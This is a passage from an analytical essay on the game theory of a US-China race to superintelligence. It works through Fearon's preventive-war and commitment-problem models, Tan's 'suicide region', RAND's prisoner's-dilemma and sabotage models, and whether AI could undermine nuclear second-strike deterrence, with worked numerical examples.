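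Racing for gain and racing out of fear may look alike from outside. If Washington rushes for gain, Beijing has good reason to rush out of fear, and each may attribute the other's conduct to greed. Some advocates of an American lead give Beijing reason to do so. Katzke and Futerman quote Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, on using AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed. A Chinese planner who read this might well conclude that some Americans would rather win alone than have peace.

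Fear alone can make a state accept terrible risks. In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of a superintelligence it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States doesn't. It considers the two outcomes equally bad, so if it cares above all about its own survival, it will build. The example assumes that an American project removes the Chinese danger and that American restraint does nothing to reduce it. If restraint brought the chance of a Chinese superintelligence below 10 per cent, the United States would hold back.

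The "Jackpot Jinx" argues that the potential gain from superintelligence is too large for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) to be stable. MAIM is a deterrence regime, proposed by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) in *Superintelligence Strategy*, in which rivals would sabotage any state's bid for AI dominance. Nuclear war would be a catastrophe for everyone, but superintelligence might bring anything from human extinction to superabundance. The "Jackpot Jinx" therefore assigns the winner a potentially infinite payoff in its matrix and concludes that an all-out bid for superintelligence always beats moderate, controlled development.

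If winning alone is worth more than mutual restraint, then restraint fails, but a payoff of 1.5 for winning is enough to show this. An infinite payoff proves too much, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of it outweighs any finite loss. By the same reasoning, starting a nuclear war for that chance would be worthwhile. If extinction also counts as an infinite loss, the calculation has no answer.

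The incentive to strike first depends on how much better it is to rush and win alone than to hold back, and this difference need not grow with the prize. Suppose a controlled superintelligence is worth 100, an uncontrolled one is worth −100, and rushing carries a 30 per cent risk of losing control. Rushing to win alone is then worth 40 on average. If slower joint development would safely give each side half the prize, restraint is better, at 50. It is still better if the prize and the possible loss are both ten times as large. Rushing becomes better if the prize grows enough while the possible loss stays the same. For example, with a prize of 1,000 and a loss of 100, rushing is worth 670 and restraint 500.

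The Jackpot Jinx also allows the loser's payoff to range from disaster to nearly as much as the winner's. A loser who expected a generous share of the abundance would have little reason to race or attack out of fear. The strength of that fear therefore depends largely on whether the leader could credibly promise a share.

### Fear of a future peace

Schelling's P measures the fear that a rival is about to strike, which is a motive for preemption. But a state that is falling behind may have reason to attack even if it is sure that nobody is about to attack it. Katzke and Futerman call a strike on American data centres "preemptive" because it would come before the superintelligence existed, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* uses the word in the same way. By the usual definitions, both describe a preventive attack, since a model still in training is not about to be used in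 an attack. A strike would be preemptive if a state believed that its rival had finished the system and was about to use it.

Fearon thinks preventive motives have mattered more in history than preemptive ones. He cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor, who held that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 started as a preventive war. On Fearon's account, a declining state attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not because it fears being attacked later. His example is the war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have gained great bargaining power over American oil supplies, even though it would not have invaded the United States. Similarly, China would have reason to fear an American superintelligence if it expected that the United States could then dictate terms, over Taiwan for instance, even if it did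 not expect an American attack.

In 1914 German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia might have liked to promise not to push too hard in the Balkans, but a stronger Russia would have had no reason to keep that promise. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself, since the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, but he thinks it made them much more willing to risk war.

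### The promise a rising state cannot make

War is destructive, so there is nearly always some division of the stakes that both sides would prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to agree on one. One reason is that each side hides what it knows about its own strength and resolve. Another is the *commitment problem*, in which both sides can see a good bargain, but at least one will have reason to break it later and no higher authority can enforce it.

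In Fearon's model of preventive war, two states divide a stake in each period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or fights. The winner of a war takes the whole stake from then on. Both states know each other's strength and intentions.

In an example with invented numbers, the stake is worth 1 per period and each state values the next period at 0.9 times the present one, so the whole stream is worth 10. The state that is behind in AI, the laggard, has a 0.4 chance of winning a war today. Next period the leader's new system will cut this chance to 0.05. If war lowers the laggard's payoff by 1, fighting now is worth 0.4 × 10 − 1 = 3. Fighting later would be worth 0.05 × 10 − 1 = −0.5, less than getting nothing, so the leader can demand the whole stake in every later period. The most the leader can offer is the whole stake today, which is worth only 1,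 so the laggard attacks.

This is a bad result for both. If the leader gave the laggard 35 per cent of the stake in every period, the laggard would get 3.5 instead of 3. The leader would keep 6.5, whereas a war in which it also lost 1 would leave it with 5. But once the leader finished its system, it could stop sharing and the laggard couldn't prevent it. The laggard knows this today, and would know it even if the present leaders sincerely meant to keep sharing.

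Small changes to the example can restore peace:

| | Fighting now | The most that peace can offer | What the laggard does |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sudden fall, war costs 1** | 3 | 1 | Attacks |
| **Sudden fall, war costs 3.5** | 0.5 | 1 | Keeps the peace |
| **Same fall spread evenly over seven periods, war costs 1** | 3 | 3.25 | Keeps the peace |
| **One-off 20 per cent chance of the sudden fall, war costs 1** | 3 | 3.16 | Keeps the peace |

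If the laggard's strength falls gradually, it will still be strong enough next period to insist on a decent share, so it can wait. If its strength might not fall at all, the laggard will probably keep it, and would attack only if it put the chance of the fall above about 26 per cent.

The political scientist Robert Powell generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), showing that bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the bargaining surplus. That surplus is what remains of the total after subtracting what each side could secure by fighting. The speed of an intelligence explosion therefore matters, and Rendall and colleagues observe that superintelligence might arrive slowly enough for states to adapt. But a slow arrival could also be dangerous. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the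 political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the danger comes largely from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, in which states may miscalculate. Powell's rule does not cover this danger because it assumes that both sides know how strong they are.

Powell also applies the same rule to preemption. A state that chooses to bargain gives its rival the chance to strike first, so power shifts to the rival at once. Suppose that striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by 20 percentage points and that war destroys a tenth of what is at stake. Any division will then leave at least one side wanting to attack. If war destroys a quarter, some divisions will leave neither side wanting to attack. The rule also covers bargaining over sources of power. Finland refused to cede a few tiny islands to Stalin in 1939, partly because it expected him to use them to press for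 more. Advanced chips could raise the same problem, since a state that gave them up would be weaker in the next negotiation.

How far this applies to AI depends on whether a lead could cut a nuclear power's prospects as sharply as in the illustration. Fearon himself doubts it, arguing in the Perry World House collection that AGI will not overturn mutual nuclear vulnerability. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that a rival might also doubt whether the United States was on track to get a decisive advantage, or would want to use it to threaten the rival's survival. Each doubt makes the expected fall in prospects smaller. The model may also exaggerate what the laggard gains by fighting, because it assumes that war settles the matter for good, while a strike on data centres might only delay the leader. But Katzke and Futerman think an attacker might expect to keep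 such a strike limited, and so expect to lose little by attacking.

Better information would not necessarily avert a preventive war. Powell notes that Britain became more willing to fight in 1939 as it grew surer of what Hitler wanted, because it saw that no concession it could accept would satisfy him. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* recommends more openness about AI capabilities but concedes that a state may become more alarmed as it learns more about its rival's programme.

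## Game-theoretic models of the AGI race

Schelling's models of bombers and Fearon's models of armies need new payoffs before they can be applied to AI. Other researchers have modelled the AI race directly. The usual starting point is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses how careful to be, and care slows it down. The risk of disaster depends on the teams' skill, and it can rise if there are more teams or if they mind more about losing to one another. More surprisingly, it can also rise when teams know about one another's progress, because a leader who knows that a rival is close behind has reason to take less care.

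The teams in that model are already racing. Three later models address why states would start racing, and their results differ on whether the risk of a shared catastrophe would slow anyone down.

### Why investors usually wait

*The Suicide Region*, by the finance researcher David Tan (2025), starts from real options theory, which assigns a value to the chance to invest later. Suppose a factory costs 10 to build and in a year will be worth either 20 or 4, with equal probability. Building today earns 2 on average. Waiting a year and building only if the factory is worth 20 earns 10 half the time, or 5 on average, ignoring the cost of delay. If the two possible values are instead 24 and 0, building today still earns 2 on average, but waiting earns 7. Greater uncertainty about the investment therefore makes waiting more valuable.

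This argument for waiting is weaker when there is a competitor, because an investor who waits may lose the market. But even in a race for a single patent, enough uncertainty can keep both firms waiting. Tan borrows a comparison of such firms to marathon runners who pace each other and delay the sprint until the course ahead is clear. In these models, a firm whose investment fails loses what it spent but does not harm its rival.

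The theory therefore seems to predict caution about AGI, which is an extremely uncertain investment. Tan built his model to explain why the United States and China are both speeding up instead, even though prominent people in the industry say openly that AGI might cause a catastrophe.

### The suicide region

Two states can each deploy AGI at any time, and the game ends when one of them does. Tan uses five quantities:

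- V is the economic value of AGI, which drifts up and down unpredictably.
- I is the cost of the investment.
- D is the harm that a catastrophe would do to each state.
- S is the share of the value that goes to the state that comes second.
- π is the probability that the system is safe, which rises with the time spent on safety research, quickly at first and then more slowly.

The payoffs are

first to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

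second: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same in both lines, because a state that holds back gets no protection from its rival's failure. It therefore cancels out when we compare them. Going first is better than going second whenever

V > I / [(1 − 2S)π]

Tan calls this value of V the preemption threshold, and D does not appear in it. Whether deployment is worthwhile at all is a separate matter. For the first state to expect a gain, its payoff must be above zero, which requires

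V > [I + (1 − π)D] / [(1 − S)π]

This is the survival threshold, and it rises with D. The *suicide region* is the range between the two thresholds, where a state expects to lose by deploying AGI but expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

If the second state's share is below one half, the region exists whenever (1 − π)D > SI / (1 − 2S). This condition follows from the two thresholds, though Tan prints a different one. When the winner takes everything, S is 0, and the region exists if there is any risk of catastrophe.

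Suppose, for example, that AGI is worth 100, the investment costs 10, the winner takes everything and the system has an 80 per cent chance of being safe:

| Harm to each state (D) | Going first | Going second | Preemption threshold | Survival threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 |
| 500 | −30 | −100 | 12.5 | 137.5 |
| 5,000 | −930 | −1,000 | 12.5 | 1,262.5 |

Going first is better by 70 in every row. With a D of 500, an AGI worth 100 falls inside the suicide region.

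The advantage of going first grows if a state thinks its own safety work is better than its rival's, and both states can think this even though at least one must be wrong. Tan calls the extra incentive a "saviour premium" and finds this kind of reasoning in public statements by Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Suppose D is 500 and a state puts its own chance of building a safe system at 80 per cent and its rival's at 70. The advantage of going first then rises from 70 to 120, and the state would rather deploy a worthless AGI than let its rival deploy one.

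### What happens if both states wait

Tan compares going first with going second, but both states might also wait. In the example, mutual waiting is worth at least 0, which is better than −30 or −100. A state in the suicide region would therefore prefer that nobody deployed AGI, and deploys only because it expects its rival to. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* makes the same argument for a policy audience. In its account, Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

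This is Schelling's problem, so we can use his formula to calculate how much suspicion the two states could tolerate. Suppose that if both rush, each has an even chance of being first, which makes a mutual rush worth −65 when D is 500. A state then does better to wait if it thinks the chance of its rival rushing is below 46 per cent. When D is 5,000, the limit rises to 96 per cent. The catastrophe cancels out only for a state that is sure its rival will deploy, so a worse catastrophe gives an unsure state a strong reason to wait. This holds even with the saviour premium, which lowers the limits to 33 and 77 per cent.

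The same omission affects Tan's comparison with nuclear deterrence. He finds that the prize needed to justify a nuclear first strike grows with the expected destruction, whereas the threshold for deploying AGI does not change. But he assumes that a state that holds back from a nuclear strike will survive, while a state that holds back from deploying AGI will see its rival deploy first. Much of the contrast comes from these different assumptions about what the rival will do. Tan could reply that the threat of retaliation restrains a nuclear rival and nothing similar restrains an AI developer. That is partly true, but a rival in the suicide region also expects to lose by deploying.

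It also matters for what Tan calls "warning shots", AI disasters that are serious but survivable. He expects them to have little effect on the race, since they would only raise each state's estimate of D. If both states could wait, a disaster that visibly frightened both governments might slow them considerably. A disaster that frightened only one would slow them less, because that government would still have to worry about the other.

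Neither threshold includes uncertainty, which was the original reason for waiting. The survival threshold is the point at which the first state breaks even, and an investor with no rivals would normally hold out for more than that. So deployment might be too early even when Tan's model would allow it.

### Sharing the prize and watching the rival

Tan doubts that a voluntary pause would work, because it would leave the payoffs as they are. He proposes changing them, mainly by promising part of the prize to whichever state comes second. The share that closes the suicide region is

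S* = (1 − π)D / [I + 2(1 − π)D]

This share is 47.6 per cent when D is 500 and 49.8 per cent when D is 5,000, so the winner must give away almost half if the expected catastrophe is large compared with the investment. At this share, a state also waits to deploy until deployment is worthwhile for the two states taken together. This test is stricter than the survival threshold in the table, because a state that looks only at its own losses ignores the harm a catastrophe would do to the other.

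A smaller share could still help if both states can wait. In the example with a D of 500, promising the loser 20 per cent raises the tolerable risk of a rush from 46 to 71 per cent. But the promise has to be believable, and a state with a decisive lead would have the commitment problem that Fearon described.

Tan also considers making the first state put up collateral, which it would forfeit if it deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The collateral would have to be 2D, twice the harm to one state, because a catastrophe would harm both. Tan concedes that nobody could post that much for a global catastrophe, but argues that a smaller amount would narrow the region and might work well for lesser disasters. Between states, it would also be hard to find someone who could collect the collateral.

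Tan concludes that verification could make the race either safer or more dangerous. If reliable monitoring showed that a rival could not deploy AGI for years, the leading state could stop worrying about preemption and spend the time on safety. But near the end of the race, the lagging state would learn from the same monitoring that it was about to lose, and it might deploy an unfinished and unsafe system in self-defence. Tan therefore wants verification combined with prize-sharing, so that the laggard has less to fear from coming second.

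He argues for this in words, because the equations already assume that each state knows everything about the other. The reasoning is plausible, and information has a similar effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. But it requires the laggard to have a system it can rush out, and a state two years behind might see that the race was about to end and have none.

### When accelerating pays whatever the rival does

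In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) include the outcome in which both states hold back. They wanted to explain the incentive to race, which they thought *Racing to the Precipice* had left out. In their model, two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one of them develops AGI whatever they choose, so holding back means proceeding more carefully, not stopping.

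The country that reaches AGI first receives a payoff of A, and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both payoffs fall by c because of the added risk of misuse, loss of control or war.

A country that accelerates while its rival does not raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x, so its expected gain is (0.5 − x)(A − B). Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does if

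(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

The game is then a prisoner's dilemma. If c is larger than the gain, it is an assurance game, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

For example, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2, so that the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 80 = 24:

| Shared cost (c) | Both hold back | Accelerate alone | Both accelerate | Hold back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 60 | 74 | 50 | 26 |
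| 40 | 60 | 44 | 20 | −4 |

When c is 10, a country accelerates even if it is certain that its rival will not, but when c is 40, it accelerates only if it expects its rival to. The risk is a reason to hold back only until the rival accelerates. After that, both countries bear c whatever else happens, so the risk cancels out, as it does for Tan.

We can add Schelling's P, the chance that the rival will accelerate regardless. In the coordination game, holding back is better when

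P < 1 − (0.5 − x)(A − B) / c

This has the same form as Schelling's condition, P < 1 − h, except that the ratio of the prize to the shared risk replaces the value of surprise. A country can tolerate a 40 per cent chance that its rival will accelerate if c is 40, and a 90 per cent chance if c is 240.

*A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) argues that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state. In the RAND model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint is rational only if both states think the shared risk exceeds the gain from accelerating and each trusts the other enough. Abraham and colleagues do not estimate the risk or the gain. They conclude that both countries would need a common view of the danger and a way to verify each other's actions.

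Their model rules out one hopeful case by assuming that a second accelerating country adds no risk. Suppose instead that one accelerating country creates a cost of 40 and two create a cost of 70. A country whose rival accelerates now expects −10 from joining in and −4 from holding back, so it holds back. In general, restraint is best whatever the rival does if the first racer's risk and the extra risk from the second are each larger than the gain from accelerating. The discussion of a forum post, *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, reaches a similar conclusion. If only the winner's AI can cause a disaster, restraint is best whatever the rival does only when disaster is certain. If the loser's AI can cause one too, restraint can be best even when disaster is not certain. The case for restraint therefore depends heavily on whether an AI project that loses the race is still dangerous.

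### What safer research earns in the meantime

Countries don't choose their pace once and for all, so Abraham and colleagues also study a race over many rounds. In each round AGI fails to arrive with probability p, and both countries then collect a return from ordinary progress in AI. Call this return C for each country if both hold back, and F for a country that accelerates alone. If the countries must pick one pace and keep to it, mutual restraint is an equilibrium when

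[(1 − p) / p] × [(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c] < C − F

In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose the gain is 24 and the cost is 10. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, restraint lasts provided that careful research earns at least 1.6 more per round than accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must earn at least 14 more. Modest commercial rewards for safety could therefore hold back a race while AGI is distant, but not when it is close.

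Nobody has shown that careful research earns more. A company that ships first usually expects to make more money, which would make F larger than C. C might be larger if customers avoided unreliable systems, or if accidents led to a public backlash that delayed the fast developer, a possibility that Abraham and colleagues mention.

Restraint can survive without this advantage if countries respond to each other. Under a repeated-game strategy called a grim trigger, both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate permanently. Suppose each country earns 2 per round under mutual restraint, 1 if both accelerate and 4 if it accelerates alone. With a 10 per cent chance of AGI per round, keeping to the agreement is worth 78 in total and breaking it is worth 64. With a 50 per cent chance, keeping it is worth 62 and breaking it 64.5, because the race may well end before the other country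 can retaliate. Like Tan, the RAND researchers find that restraint is hardest to maintain near the finish, though in their model this doesn't depend on learning anything new about the rival.

In this version, p is the same whether or not the countries accelerate, so accelerating changes who gets AGI first but not when it arrives. This is odd for a model of a race. If accelerating also brought AGI closer, each round of racing would leave less time to restore an agreement.

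### Sabotage, weapons and first strikes

Another RAND paper, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a bleaker one-shot game. The economies of the United States and China would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

States might behave this way if they care about their lead as well as their growth. Suppose, for illustration, that both states grow by 4 if they cooperate and by 1 if they sabotage each other, while a lone saboteur grows by 3 and its victim by 0. If each state values its growth plus its lead over the other, mutual cooperation is worth 4 to each and mutual sabotage is worth 1. A lone saboteur gets 3 + 3 = 6, and its victim gets 0 − 3 = −3. Each state then does better by sabotaging, whatever the other does, even though a lone saboteur grows less than it would if both cooperated.

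Root adds three complications: repeated play, preemptive strikes, and "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible. Each makes competition stronger and the relationship less stable. Wonder weapons do this by making it more valuable to be ahead and more dangerous to be behind.

The effect of repetition is more surprising, because repetition can support restraint in Abraham and colleagues' model. One possible explanation is that, as with Fearon's gunslingers, the victim may be unable to punish the cheat. If cheating can produce a decisive weapon, more rounds mean more chances to get one. A preemptive strike would similarly remove the rival that was supposed to punish the attacker.

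Root finally adds cumulative risks that both states share, from misuse, misalignment and the spread of dangerous AI to others. These risks, Root finds, could make cooperation against proliferation possible. Suppose that, in the invented example, any sabotage also gives both states an expected loss of 3. Sabotaging a cooperative rival is now worth 3, less than the 4 from cooperating, so each state will cooperate if it trusts the other to. Root therefore agrees with Abraham and colleagues, and disagrees with Tan, that a large enough shared danger can change the game.

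### Which races run on fear

Judged by whether a state would hold back if it were sure of its rival, the models contain both fear and temptation, depending on the payoffs:

| | Racing for the prize | Racing out of fear |
|---|---|---|
| **Tan** | AGI is worth more than the survival threshold | AGI is worth an amount inside the suicide region |
| **Abraham and colleagues** | The gain from accelerating exceeds the shared cost | The shared cost exceeds the gain, but neither trusts the other |
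| **Root** | The one-shot sabotage game | Possible once shared risks are large |

A preemptive strike need not involve the reciprocal fear that Schelling described. If a state would benefit from sabotaging even a peaceful rival, it has a reason to strike whether or not it fears an attack. *Racing to the Precipice* combines the motives of gain and fear, since its teams want to win and may also dread a particular rival's victory.

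Neither Tan's model nor that of Abraham and colleagues explains where fear comes from, even where fear appears in it. Neither includes anything like Schelling's false alarms or his small chance that a government will act irrationally. In the coordination game, the outcomes where both countries hold back and where both accelerate are stable, and the model does not determine which one they reach.

### Private doubts, slow leads and extra players

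Both models also assume that the two sides agree about the payoffs. Chassang and Padro i Miquel's result suggests that this makes restraint look safer than it is. If the sides have slight private doubts about the payoffs, each must be willing to hold back even when it sees a 50% chance that the other will accelerate. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, the shared cost must then be at least twice the gain from accelerating. In the example above, it would have to be 48 rather than 24, so a cost of 40 would not be enough. Tan's example also fails this test with a D of 500, but passes with a D of 5,000.

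A gradual lead would probably make restraint easier. Abraham and colleagues define AGI as a sudden break with earlier AI, but they acknowledge that a country might do well to let its rival go first and then copy the result. If the country that comes second receives 80 instead of 20 in their model, the gain from accelerating falls from 24 to 6, and a shared cost of 10 is enough to end the prisoner's dilemma. They also note some evidence that China is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in building the most advanced models. In that case the two countries might have different payoffs, and only one of them might be racing.

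Tan argues that his cancellation effect would survive in a race among many states, because a catastrophe caused by any one of them would harm them all. But more players would make restraint harder, because each added rival raises the chance that somebody accelerates. If a country can tolerate a 40 per cent risk of this, one rival with a 10 per cent chance of accelerating is well within its limit. With five such rivals acting independently, the chance that at least one accelerates is 41 per cent.

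Some of those players would be companies. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct the firms, but the leading American companies compete with one another as well as with China. Each may hope to win much of the prize while other people bear most of the harm from a serious accident. Even if two governments agreed to hold back, they would still have to restrain their own companies, and neither model includes a company that refuses to comply.

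## Whether the loser of an AI race could still retaliate

During the Cold War, the best way to reduce the fear of surprise attack was to have a force that could survive one, such as missile submarines at sea. The models of the AGI race by Tan and by Abraham and colleagues have no equivalent, because the game ends once one state has AGI and the loser cannot retaliate.

Whether a real loser would be so helpless depends on what a second strike means here. Applied to AI, the term could refer to any of three abilities:

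- an AI programme's ability to survive an attack and continue,
- a laggard's ability to catch up after its rival's *breakout*, a rapid move from a contestable lead towards a decisive one, and
- a laggard's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons.

### Why a data centre is not a submarine

No part of an AI programme can deter an attack the way a missile submarine does, because no part is both hard to destroy and able to do terrible damage soon after an attack, however rich or advanced the attacker is.

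Data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. A trained model is easier to protect because it is a computer file, and its owner can cheaply hide copies in many places. But running a copy takes a great many chips, and training a successor takes more. Even a programme that survived undamaged would not hurt the attacker. In the Perry World House collection, the political scientist Karl Mueller separates measures that make an attack unlikely to succeed, such as hardening or hiding AI facilities, from threats to do the attacker more harm than the attack is worth. Hidden copies of a model belong to the first group. They might deter an attacker who hoped to end the programme for good, but not one who only wanted to gain a year.

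The ability to catch up after a breakout is an even weaker deterrent. If the leader's advantage is decisive, the laggard by definition cannot catch up, so it lacks this ability when it needs it most. If the advantage is not decisive, the laggard may eventually catch up, but this does the leader no immediate harm. The laggard also has no good way to prove beforehand that it could catch up with a technology nobody has built yet, whereas a state can prove that its missiles work by testing one.

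The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, by contrast, already exists and does not depend on who is ahead in AI. Fearon relies on this in *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, his chapter in the Perry World House collection. North Korea has about 2 per cent of China's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless another great power protected it. Its weapons now make it quite secure against invasion. On Fearon's account, nuclear weapons turned the worst conflicts between great powers from wrestling matches, which the stronger side wins, into auctions, in which each side bids by running a risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can therefore win even if it is much weaker.

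If nuclear weapons still protected the loser's territory and government after AGI arrived, losing the race would be much less frightening. If that protection cut the loss from 10 to 0.5 in Schelling's matrix, a state could tolerate a 50 per cent risk that its rival would rush, up from about 5 per cent. It would also matter less whether the loser's data centres could survive an attack or its researchers could catch up.

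However, nuclear weapons would not protect the loser from everything, because a threat to start a nuclear war is believable only over something a state cares about enormously. Fearon accepts that AGI might help a state seize marginal territory, and he worries about AI-driven influence campaigns that erode trust within a society. The loser could keep its independence and still lose much of its trade, influence and disputed land.

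According to commentary published by Lawfare, the winner of the AGI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence remains intact, but if AGI undermines deterrence, everyone is in danger, whoever wins.

### The case that AI could disarm a nuclear power

Leopold Aschenbrenner expects AI to undermine nuclear deterrence. In a passage from his 2024 essays quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, he predicts that the leader will have an advantage "decisive even against nuclear deterrents" and will be able to destroy a rival's military power without taking significant casualties. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang are more guarded. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a forum post about their strategy, calls undermining mutual assured destruction "a high bar" but says a state with superintelligence might have several ways to do it.

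In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in November 2025, Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace sort the ways an attacker could prevent retaliation into three groups. The attacker could find and destroy all of its rival's weapons at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry the order to retaliate. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever was left. The attacker could also combine these methods. A cyberattack that only delayed the victim's response would give the attacker more time to hunt for launchers, and good defences would let it miss a few.

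AI could plausibly help with each of these. The United States probably collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine, and AI is good at the kind of pattern recognition needed to search them for mobile missile launchers. AI might combine faint traces from many sensors to track submarines. It might also find weaknesses in command networks, tell real warheads from decoys, or help design cheaper interceptors.

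In the most detailed recent version of the argument, *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that the enormous cost of attacking nuclear forces has protected them, and that this cost could fall by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s. He uses the *cost-exchange ratio*, which compares what one side pays for an extra weapon with what the other pays to neutralize it. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, the defender has to spend far more than the side building missiles. If AI cuts the price of the interceptor to $100,000 and the side building missiles has no such AI, it can no longer restore its deterrent by building more of them.

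Pimpale supports this with the accounts of two space-launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of their spending, and administration and sales take another 21 or 22 per cent. Most of this is mental work that AI might do. But even if AI eliminated all these expenses, the companies would still have to make and launch rockets, which takes 31 to 51 per cent of their current spending, so their costs would fall by a factor of two or three. Cutting costs tenfold would also require large savings in manufacturing and among suppliers. Pimpale thinks these are possible, since a device that helps a satellite find its orientation can cost over $100,000 though its parts may cost only a few thousand.

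The retaliating side can also use cheap decoys. Suppose that each $1 million missile releases twenty decoys at $5,000 each, and that the defence cannot tell them from the warhead. Even if interceptors fall to a hundredth of their old price, or $100,000 each, the defence needs 21 of them, at a total of $2.1 million, to stop a missile that cost $1.1 million with its decoys. The missile is again cheaper than the defence against it. The result therefore depends less on the price of interceptors than on whether AI becomes better at recognizing decoys or at designing them.

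### Why a disarming strike would be so hard

Fearon complains that people who argue about superintelligence often allow it any power that the laws of physics permit. If someone suggests cutting nuclear command systems off from outside networks, others reply that the AI will brainwash the officers. If someone suggests smuggling bombs past a perfect missile shield, they reply that the AI will detect every smuggler. Fearon compares the debate to Calvinball, a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they play. He thinks it is more useful to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do.

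An attacker can't predict a random choice made in private, such as a coin toss. A general who chooses a route or launch site at random can't give the choice away in advance, because he doesn't know it himself. The attacker would also struggle to work out the odds of success for a plan that nobody can rehearse. To disarm a nuclear power, thousands of sensors, missiles, programs and people would have to work almost perfectly at the same moment, on the first attempt, against an enemy trying to confuse them. AI could improve the simulations, but Fearon doubts that anyone could tell whether they were right.

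This also applies to cyberattacks. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that an attacker cannot test malware on the real command network, because the test might look like the start of a war. The attacker would have to test the malware on a model instead, built from whatever it knew about a network that is one of its rival's best-kept secrets.

The weapons themselves are also hard to find and hit. Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of noisy water that blocks radar, and they are so quiet that they have sometimes collided. A submarine that escapes may carry as many as 200 warheads. Mobile launchers are easier to find, but their owners can use netting and dummy vehicles, or drive faster. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, adds that an attacker who finds a launcher must still pass its location to a weapon, and the launcher may move before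 the weapon arrives.

Some command systems are designed to keep working after an attack on the leadership. According to Winter-Levy and Lalwani, some bunkers are about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct hit. British submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort", which may contain an order to retaliate and which the captain opens after concluding that an attack has destroyed the country. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, to ensure retaliation even if the leadership was dead, though Horowitz notes that accounts disagree on how it functioned and whether it was ever fully deployed. LawAI, a research institute, says American nuclear weapons can't be hacked directly because they are not networked, but that a cyberattack might reach the systems that transmit launch orders. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also consider cyberattack the most plausible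 route of attack and the hardest to assess.

The United States has discussed spending about $3.5 trillion over twenty years on a missile defence system that might stop North Korea's long-range missiles but certainly not Russia's. Even a perfect missile defence would not stop weapons that arrive by other means. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part out of worry about American missile defences. Fearon mentions hiding bombs in the enemy's country in advance and, if submarines ever become easy to detect at sea, putting missile submarines in Lake Superior or Lake Baikal.

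Many of these countermeasures are cheap and require no advanced AI, which is the best reason to think that a country that fell behind could keep its deterrent. But they take time to put in place. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical in which the United States had perfected an intercontinental missile in the mid-1950s, when the Soviets still relied on bombers. American leaders would have been strongly tempted to strike before the Soviets could disperse their forces. In practice, weapons improved slowly enough for each side to adapt, but according to the post, this would probably not hold if AI automated military research.

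Winter-Levy agrees that the answer depends on whether AI creates new threats faster than rivals can respond. The US Navy's tracking of Soviet submarines from the 1960s to the 1980s is a partial precedent. It was better than people commonly suppose, partly because the Soviets were slow to make their submarines quieter, but it was never good enough for a disarming strike. Winter-Levy also notes that some advances would be less visible than others. A rival would see thousands of new satellites or interceptors and have years to react, but it might not notice that AI had begun to extract more information from data the United States already collected.

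### Three hundred warheads

How good would an attack have to be? Suppose a state has 300 warheads and its rival can destroy each one with probability 0.99. If the outcomes are independent, three warheads survive on average. The chance that none survives is

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

or about 5 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would have to succeed against each warhead with a probability of about 99.98 per cent. This is why a large arsenal seems so safe. Even an attacker with astonishing technology would very probably lose some cities.

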